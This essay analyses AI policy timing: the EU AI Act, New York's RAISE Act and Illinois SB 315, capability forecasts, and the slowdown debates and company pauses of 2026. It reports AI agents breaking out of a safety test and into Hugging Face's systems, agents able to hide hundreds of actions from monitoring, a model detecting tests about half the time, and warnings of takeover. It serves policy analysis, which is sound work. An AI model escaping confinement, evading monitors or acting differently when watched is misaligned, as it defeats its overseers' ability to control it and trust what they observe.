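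New York moved faster, but its RAISE Act still took more than nine months to become law. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* dates the bill's introduction to 5 March 2025. Legislators passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that state procedure gave her until the end of the year and let her negotiate changes to a bill that had already passed. Other plans stall before they reach a legislature. In January 2025, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected Britain's promised bill on frontier AI within weeks, but the British government's AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill.

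Institutions also need time to raise money and hire staff. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York announced a centre for evaluating advanced AI in January 2026, with $55 million in donations and capital, and launched it about ten months later. On 17 November, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

The building step caused the EU the most trouble, although officials had started it early. In May 2023, a year before the Council approved the Act, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the detailed technical standards. Companies want these because the law presumes that a system built to a published standard complies. The deadline was 30 April 2025, but Marcelin and Killmayer cite news reports from that month that the work would run into 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, such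 as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that lawmakers wanted standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement began.

Illinois was the quickest of the three. Its bill, SB 315, began in January 2025 as a technical amendment to a law on predatory loans, and the state senate replaced the whole text in May 2026. The AI proposal is better dated from 3 February 2026, when an earlier bill with the same title appeared, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB3312*. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July.

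| Law and duties | Proposed | Adopted or signed | In effect | Months from proposal to effect | Months from adoption to effect | The same in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Aug 2025 | 51 | 14 | 3.6 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Dec 2027 (first set for Aug 2026) | 79 | 42 | 10.6 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Aug 2028 (first set for Aug 2027) | 87 | 50 | 12.6 |
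| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | 22 | 12 | 3.1 |
| Illinois SB 315, most duties | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2027 | 11 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Illinois SB 315, yearly audits | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2028 | 23 | 18 | 4.5 |

The last column assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months. Horizons grew more slowly before 2024, so the column counts doublings only from adoption, which leaves out the EU's negotiations. The 18 months between the governor's signature and the first Illinois audits equal 4.5 doublings, or about 23-fold growth. If the trend holds, models that could do a day's work when the governor signed will have successors that can do slightly more than a month's work by the first audits. The EU's postponement for stand-alone systems adds 16 months, or four doublings.

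Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers moved the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028 during passage. In the signed law, the 2028 date applies to audits and certain other duties. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the period before then as time for developers to build compliance programmes. Auditors also need time to prepare, because few organisations have ever audited a frontier developer.

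Legislatures can move quickly when they face a deadline. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Eight months is fast for the EU, but the law mostly delayed companies' duties, and it is easier to agree on a delay than on new duties.

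A planner can also work backwards from a capability to find when work on a law must start. If the law takes 22 months, like New York's, work must start 5.5 doublings before AI reaches the capability, when the time horizon is about one forty-fifth of the target. For a target of tasks that take a person a working month, the horizon at that point is 3.7 hours, close to METR's estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025. New York legislators introduced their bill five months before GPT-5 came out, so by this calculation they started in time. But the law mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and any protection that officials design after reading those reports will take more months.

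### Disasters that people saw coming

*Predictable Surprises* (2004), by the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, examines similar failures outside AI, in which disasters caught leaders off guard although they already had the information they needed to anticipate them. Its cases include the weak airline security before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. Such problems get worse over time, and fixing them means accepting a definite loss now to avoid a larger but uncertain one later. Bazerman and Watkins argue that leaders fail to act partly because people discount the future and play down dangers they have never experienced. Organisations also scatter the relevant information among departments, and groups that profit from the status quo lobby to keep it.

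Parts of this account fit AI well. Writing in Down To Earth, Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast of McGill University describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety test and into Hugging Face's systems. Researchers already knew that AI systems can learn to satisfy a metric instead of the goal behind it, but the people who designed the test had not planned for the route the agents took. Blanchette and Vaast connect this with fifty years of research on how warnings in organisations accumulate in fragments and never reach anyone in a form that prompts action. When no harm follows a warning, people treat that as evidence that the risk is tolerable.

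A failure to prepare is harder to call predictable when the necessary information was missing. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's first estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capabilities was much too long, but officials who planned around it were using the best figure available. People also remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, which makes it easy to call a surprise predictable afterwards. And foresight sometimes leads to action, as when AI companies switched on safeguards against biological weapons before anyone had proved that their models were dangerous.

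Lobbying also plays a part in AI policy, though its effect is hard to measure. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsors complain that large technology firms spent millions on lobbying. The sponsors are hardly neutral, and the bill passed anyway. The governor signed it with significant changes, but that alone doesn't show who persuaded her to ask for them.

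Voters may give politicians little reason to prepare. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that one dollar of preparedness prevents about 15 dollars of future damage, so a government that followed the votes would spend far too little on preparedness and a lot on relief.

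If the same incentive applies to AI, politicians will probably favour measures that use little public money, and the state laws are consistent with that. Illinois will charge large developers fees to pay for administering its act, and donations helped start New York's evaluation centre. But two cases are weak evidence, and there are other good reasons to make developers pay. If politicians do have this incentive, preparation will probably fall furthest behind where it depends on public money and nobody notices when it works, as with updating old software in hospitals.

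Healy and Malhotra's result doesn't explain why legislators in New York and Illinois acted before any AI disaster. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the Illinois bill's sponsors as broadly bipartisan. The 15-dollar figure doesn't carry over to AI either, because it comes from a long record of floods and storms, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes for calculating a return.

Even perfectly far-sighted voters would face the problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He observed that people can easily steer a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

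The AI Act shows how hard it is to write rules early. Caputo points out that it regulates "models", which was a natural word to choose when lawmakers drafted it, but that agents and larger systems built around models may now be the more important source of risk. Even so, scaling trends make Collingridge's dilemma less severe. An official in 2026 can say more about how good the next generation of models is likely to be at cyberattacks than the royal commission could about traffic deaths. Control also stays easy for longer in some cases, because a company that runs its own model can change the filter within days. The dilemma is most severe for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

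Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can later correct. The AI Act partly follows this advice by requiring the Commission to keep its criteria for the most powerful models up to date. But when legislators can easily amend a law, they can also easily postpone it. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from the EU's Council, a minister presents the package that delayed the Act's high-risk duties as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

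### Evidence about last year's models

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, calls a related problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on early signs of a risk, their measures may be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. Collingridge's problem would exist even for a technology that developed slowly, but the evidence dilemma gets worse as progress speeds up, because careful studies still take about as long as before while the models keep changing. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, appeared in 2026 but tested models from mid-2025.

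The report's own editors had the same difficulty. When they published the first edition in January 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were new and nobody was sure how much they would matter. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) described them in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* as unremarkable tools that millions of people used every day. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 per cent, and the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, from about 10 to about 25 per cent. The editors concluded that a yearly report could not keep up, and began issuing shorter updates between editions.

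The updates help institutions notice new capabilities, but they don't speed up lawmaking. Even the first update came nine months after the report, which is more than two doublings at the four-month rate. It also showed that tracking only the size of training runs can miss progress, since the year's gains had come largely without bigger runs. Bengio and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic and OpenAI, responded to the evidence dilemma by adding protections to a model as a precaution.

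Governments have two main ways to ease the dilemma, both described in the first edition of the report. They can agree in advance on measures that take effect when particular evidence appears, which is how developers' capability thresholds are meant to work. Or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release, so that missing evidence delays the product instead of the safeguard. The second approach protects people better if the danger is real, but it also holds back harmless products when tests are inconclusive, as they still often are for most abilities.

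### What officials can't see, and whom they can cite

Even a well-staffed regulator is usually looking at older models. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic was doing when METR visited, and may never release some of them. An official who follows public benchmarks therefore sees a capability later than the company's staff do and has less time to prepare for it.

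The new state laws are meant to narrow this gap. Illinois requires large developers to cover the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks. New York requires them to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. At a four-month doubling time, a model's horizon can grow by about two thirds between summaries, so quarterly reports are frequent enough to follow the trend if the developers' assessments are accurate.

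Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a developer cannot report an incident it does not know about. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases, while California allows 15 days. But OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A shorter deadline would have made little difference until OpenAI knew this.

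Experts' forecast dates differ by decades, partly because they define the milestone differently. An official can accurately cite the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 to justify waiting, or the AI Futures Project's 2027 to justify hurrying. In early 2025, officials who favoured waiting could also cite eminent researchers who thought the scaling of pre-training was hitting a wall.

Officials could avoid much of this by asking narrower questions. A rule about reporting cyberattacks depends on what models will be able to do to computer networks over the next two years, and hardly at all on when artificial general intelligence arrives. Forecasts of when models will gain those abilities differ by months more often than by decades.

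Caputo worries that forecasts may become less useful to regulators. For several years, better models came mainly from larger pre-training runs, which gave regulators what he calls "legibility and efficiency". Such runs require huge numbers of scarce chips, so a government could see which companies were about to build a stronger model and use scaling laws to estimate roughly how strong it would be. It could then place duties on a few rich companies and leave users alone. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

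Caputo argues that if progress comes from other methods, those thresholds may miss the models that matter. He also worries that if pre-training hits a ceiling, the leaders will stop pulling ahead, chips will become easier to get, and more companies will reach the frontier. As an example of how fast methods spread, he cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that replicated OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within a few months. Regulators would then have to watch many developers without being able to predict their next advances from their purchases.

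He suggests counting all the computation a model uses, including when it answers questions, and asking cloud providers to report unusually heavy use. He admits that this would be more intrusive than watching training runs, and that it would fail if dangerous abilities needed little computation. Where regulators can't track every company, he would have them track methods instead, because there are fewer of them. He also wants governments to hire more technical staff and build cheap automated tests that can keep up with more developers.

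Lawmakers have since fixed part of the problem. New York's threshold of 10^26 operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, but not the computation used to run the finished model. A developer that reached the same abilities with less training would also fall outside the law. Caputo expected that predictability might return in another form, because large companies want to know what their money will buy. If AI systems take over enough of the research, companies may be able to turn computing power into new ideas almost as reliably as they once turned it into lower loss.

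### The case that there is enough time

Some researchers think that counting capability doublings exaggerates the problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, getting people to use them and slowly reorganising work around them. A technology has most of its effects in the later stages, which move only as fast as people and organisations can change. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods planned around steam power.

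Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, they expect adoption to be slower still, because users and regulators demand proof that a system works. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences that limit harm whichever model causes it. Email filters, for example, can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. They distrust attempts to control the models themselves, because they think such controls would concentrate power in a few companies and fail badly once someone got round them.

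Other evidence from 2025 supports this. Bengio and colleagues reported limited effects on the labour market as a whole and success rates below 40 per cent on simulated customer-service work, although more than half of professional developers in one survey used AI tools regularly. The argument also makes the EU's postponement easier to defend. FEDIL lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and biometrics among the affected uses. Harm in these areas grows with adoption, not directly with the ability of the best model. The rules for general-purpose models, which are more relevant to the dangers that worry safety planners, took effect in August 2025 as planned. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that their enforcement began a year later, also as planned. But people refused loans by a faulty system in 2027 will still bear the consequences of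 the delay.

Slow adoption offers much less protection against deliberate attacks. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator before it relies on a new system, while a criminal needs only a copy that works some of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders get the same tools and can find the flaws first. That is a fair answer for a large software company with its own security team, but it helps less where defenders need months to install a fix, and those organisations are often the slowest to adopt new technology.

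In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance in an AI system and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The first system is expensive and few people have it, but others learn to match it and the price falls until almost anyone can use the capability. Toner thinks trying to stop this spread permanently would require oppressive controls and probably fail, so governments should instead use the buffer to strengthen defences against that capability.

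The buffer is attractive to planners because it begins with something they can observe. They no longer have to guess whether a capability will arrive, and a sceptical minister can see a demonstration. How much it helps depends on its length:

forecast needed = preparation time − buffer

Caputo puts the lag between leading models and their imitators at a few months to a few years. If the lag is two years, a government that takes 22 months to pass a law, as New York did, could wait for the first system to appear and still act before imitators catch up. If the lag is six months, the government would have to start 16 months before the capability exists anywhere, so it would need to rely on forecasts. Faster progress also shortens the lag. Imitators who are two doublings behind need 16 months to catch up when the doubling time is eight months, and eight months when it is four.

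Each argument applies to some risks and not to others.

| Risk | Does slow adoption give time? | Does an adaptation buffer give time? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or unfair automated decisions, lost jobs | Yes, because the harm grows with use | Some, but use matters more than access |
| Criminals and novices misusing AI for attacks | Little | Yes, until capable models are widely available |
| A state or criminal group stealing a model's weights | No | No, because the thieves get access at once |
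| Agents breaking out during training or testing | No | No, because it happens before release |
| A developer using AI to speed up its own research | No, because developers adopt their own models first | No, for the same reason |

Agents can break out and research can speed up inside the developer before a model's public release, and thieves can steal the weights then too. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe do not apply at that stage, since an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the day it finishes training. Toner's buffer starts with the first capable system, which is also when these dangers start. Outside institutions therefore have to prepare before the capability exists or depend on the developer's own controls. New York's law, which requires reporting on internal use, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's yearly independent audits of developers' compliance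 begin a year later.

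## Investment, competition and proposals to slow down

AI developers read the same forecasts as safety planners. A company that is confident more compute will produce a better model has a reason to buy the compute sooner. If it does, the model arrives earlier than the forecast implied. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to argue that the industry should slow down to regain some of the time lost for safety planning.

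### How a reliable forecast attracts money

Ganguli's team argued in 2022 that scaling laws speed up development by making large models a less risky investment. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and will earn $3 billion if the model is much better than the last one, and nothing otherwise. A company that puts the chance of success at 30 per cent expects to earn $0.9 billion, so it should not train the model. If results from small models raise its estimate to 80 per cent, it expects to earn $2.4 billion and should train it.

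The extra spending then makes the original forecast wrong. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times today's effective compute. If training compute triples every year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, effective compute grows ninefold a year and reaches that level in 25 months. If investors find the forecast convincing and pay for fivefold annual growth in training compute, effective compute reaches that level in only 20 months. A safeguard that takes two years to build would then be ready almost four months after the capability arrives, instead of a month before.

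Each company can also estimate what its rivals could train with the chips they have ordered. If it expects them to scale up, waiting means falling behind, even if it would prefer everyone to wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

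Some of the people who decided to train larger models have explained why. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that members of its founding team, then at OpenAI, worked out scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, partly because of those results. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model, Amodei told Schneider, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He said companies spent more on training instead of keeping the savings, because smarter models were so valuable.

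Amodei was still citing scaling laws in 2026, when he predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive within one to two years, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The date is his own extrapolation. In an earlier essay he had called the trillions of dollars at stake a trap, as Quartz reported.

Capital spending has grown, which is consistent with this account. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. But these totals don't show what caused the increase. The money pays for data centres that train models and also run them for customers, so spending could have risen with customer demand even if nobody had believed in scaling laws.

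OpenAI's measurements are further evidence that predictable loss can't fully explain investment in AI. In November 2026 the company published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, although they came almost three years apart. Spending on data centres rose steeply during those years, so investors must also have been responding to other things, such as rising revenue, the gains from reasoning models and the fear of losing to a rival.

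The evidence that scaling laws led to investment is strongest for GPT-3, because its developers had little revenue to base decisions on and have said that scaling laws influenced them. For the spending of 2025 and 2026, the only evidence is a correlation and statements by executives who were also raising money.

### The case for steady scaling

Developers answered the criticism that they were shortening the warning time. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one because people and institutions can adapt to each new system and regulate it while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI thought it safest for advanced AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. It also suggested that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased compute.

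Anthropic argued in *Core Views* that the most serious safety problems may appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers need access to such models to study them. The company acknowledged that building them could speed up the development it was worried about. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still defends this reasoning for the models of that time, comparing the study of alignment risks in 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that if development had paused then, researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time.

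The theoretical case for gradual progress comes largely from Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one, because even the worse version would be valuable and many companies would be trying to build it. He therefore expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If he is right, people will live with powerful but manageable systems before they face unmanageable ones.

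Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed in conversations that the institute published in 2021. He argued that the smooth curves describe quantities such as loss, and that nobody knows how these relate to the abilities that matter. He added that regulation might keep AI's economic effects small until very late, so the four-year warning might never come. His main precedent is human evolution, in which brains a few times larger than a chimpanzee's led to an enormous difference in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, whereas companies are working directly on useful AI and will build weaker versions along the way.

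Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded different forecasts on one question, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. AI systems achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is weak evidence in such a broad dispute.

OpenAI's loss figures support part of each position. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, shows loss falling from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. With that last model, OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. There were intermediate models, as Christiano expected, but people could not predict from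 them what the next one would be able to do.

### Would a pause lead to a later jump?

OpenAI's 2023 essay also relied on what is usually called the overhang argument, which concerns unused hardware. If developers stop large training runs while factories keep making chips, the first run after the pause can be far larger than any before it. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so a two-year pause could end with a 25-fold jump. A sixfold safety buffer would not cover an increase of that size, because a single run could take a model from well below the alarm level to well past the threshold.

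The size of the jump depends on what companies do during the pause. If they stop buying extra chips because they can't use them for training, the jump would come only from improvements in the chips themselves. If computation per dollar grows 40 per cent a year, the jump would be about twofold after two years. But AI companies now need huge numbers of chips to run their models for customers, and that demand would continue during a pause. This objection to the overhang argument is therefore weaker today than it was in 2023.

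The full 25-fold jump would only return developers to the level of compute they would have reached without a pause. The dangerous model would not arrive earlier, and safety teams would have had two extra years. But they would lose the chance to study intermediate models, which might have revealed problems in a milder form. Regulators could prevent much of that loss by requiring companies to increase compute in fourfold steps after the pause, with tests at each step. Three steps would cover the 25-fold increase.

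There is also little historical evidence for the overhang argument. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had leapt forward after an interruption and found no clear example. But few technologies have been deliberately paused, so his search could not have settled the question.

Better algorithms could make the jump larger. If researchers kept improving training methods on small models at the usual rate of threefold a year, two years would contribute another factor of nine, and effective compute could jump 225-fold. A long pause would need to cover research on algorithms or include a plan for using the accumulated gains gradually. The problem is much smaller for short pauses, because effective compute grows only about 1.4-fold in six weeks at the recent rate.

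### The calls to slow down in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the title of a July 2026 open letter. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because agents at several companies had broken out of tests and attacked outside systems. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

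Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing for voluntary standards because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly.

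Christiano went further in a series of lectures in November. He thought there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though he stressed that any number was a subjective opinion. He said that developers should probably slow down now, so that they have the security and oversight to stop later, when it matters more. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also saw no evidence that progress would slow by itself within four years.

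In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano called on companies to pause further progress in algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He wants them to act early because a late pause might fail. If a company built a very powerful model and then held it back, thieves might take the model or the methods for building it, and the company's restraint would achieve little. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year is very uncertain, but the case for better security doesn't depend on it, since a company that expects to need a pause in 2030 also has to protect its model from theft in the meantime.

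The AI Futures Project called for a pause or a substantial slowdown after shortening its forecasts. By Zvi's account, it would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes a law based on risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety standards that tighten as models become more capable.

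### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September it halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, restarting on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and then restarted training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring.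 OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began a trial in which it must wait 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt from this wait. Small-scale research and development continued while pre-training was delayed.

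The table shows how much time horizons would grow over each of these periods if they doubled every four months.

| Measure | Length | Growth in time horizon over that period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 6% |
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 8% |
| Anthropic's limit on research use of new models | 14 days | 8% |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | At least 6 weeks | 27% |
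| Waiting period that Amodei wants in law | 60 to 90 days | 41% to 67% |

The actual delays were probably smaller, because each company stopped only part of its work. The companies also kept releasing models. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced the delay.

Eleven days were enough to find and repair particular security flaws because a team can test whether an agent can still escape. There is no comparable test for alignment, and nobody knows how long alignment work will take. The pauses of 2026 helped the companies repair security flaws, but they were much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

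### Why a single company finds it hard to stop

Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause from the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic would rarely have to pause under this condition.

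OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements after a rival's high-risk release, but only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If several companies adopted such clauses, one careless release could still lead all of them to lower their standards.

The forecast of faster progress is a reason for everyone to slow down, but faster progress also makes it harder for any one company to do so first. If AI has doubled a competitor's pace, a company that pauses for a month falls behind by what used to be two months of progress. Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a more extreme case in which a rival has fully automated its research and uses thousands of copies of its model to do several months' work in that month.

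In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day it announced the delay, but one day of trading after a volatile first week on the stock market is very weak evidence of how investors viewed the decision.

The companies could remove much of the problem by slowing down together, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Dave Karpf thinks companies racing for market share and investors' money shouldn't set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also observes that Amodei's own company was winning the race when Amodei called for restraint. Amodei conceded in his second essay that being ahead "accelerates the field",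 and he doesn't regard self-regulation as a complete solution either. They disagree mainly about how much to trust companies until there is a law.

### Objections from Trump and Huang

President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*. By Amodei's figures, if American developers lead by six to twelve months, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A delay of one or two years would use up all of it unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

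Chinese developers might slow down somewhat even without an agreement, because those who copy the leaders' methods have less to copy when the leaders wait. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips to China and guard against theft. But he can't get the full year or two from American restraint alone, so his plan depends on its third step, agreement with China. The first reaction there was unpromising. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

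Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed slowing down. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* quotes him saying in September that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". He added that Nvidia would never deliver unsafe products, and has called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He had been more cautious in August, when he said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

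Huang's company profits from every large training run, which is a reason to treat his view with care but doesn't refute it. Good engineering often improves both speed and safety. However, his promise about unsafe products covers what a company delivers to customers, and the agents that broke into outside systems did so during testing and training. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public. That would also fail to prevent incidents during testing and training.

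Another objection comes from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against a bad regulator and would let the richest developers write the rules. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) suggests that a law of this kind would have a better chance in the Congress that takes office in January 2027, but Trump could veto it.

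### Choosing when to slow down

Slowdown proposals use three kinds of trigger, and each depends on a different forecast.

| Trigger | Example | Forecast needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anthropic's delay until January 2027 | When the capability will arrive, and how long the safeguards will take | The slowdown may come too early or too late |
| A capability threshold | OpenAI's proposed limits on loss | Whether the next training run could cross the threshold | The measure may miss the dangerous ability |
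| A growth rate | A ceiling on training compute that rises slowly | How fast safeguards can improve, and how much better algorithms will add | Developers may find a faster route that the limit does not cover |

A fixed date is the easiest to write into a rule and to check. But METR's trend fits give dates from January 2027 to February 2028 for models that can do a month's work. A six-month pause beginning in July 2027 would start six months too late on the fastest fit and end before the capability arrived on the slowest. Fixed dates work better for a known task, such as moving a model's weights to a more secure system. Anthropic has kept some flexibility by saying it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

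A threshold makes the slowdown last as long as the safety problem does. Rodriguez compares it to requiring a builder to prove that a skyscraper is safe before adding more floors. Applying the rule requires recognising when a model has reached the threshold, but not forecasting the date. She reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour there was weak evidence of safety. Testing also requires a trained model, and by then someone might already have stolen the model or it might try to escape.

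Pachocki's proposal avoids the second problem by setting limits on loss, which a developer can forecast before training. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a defined milestone. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the plan does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

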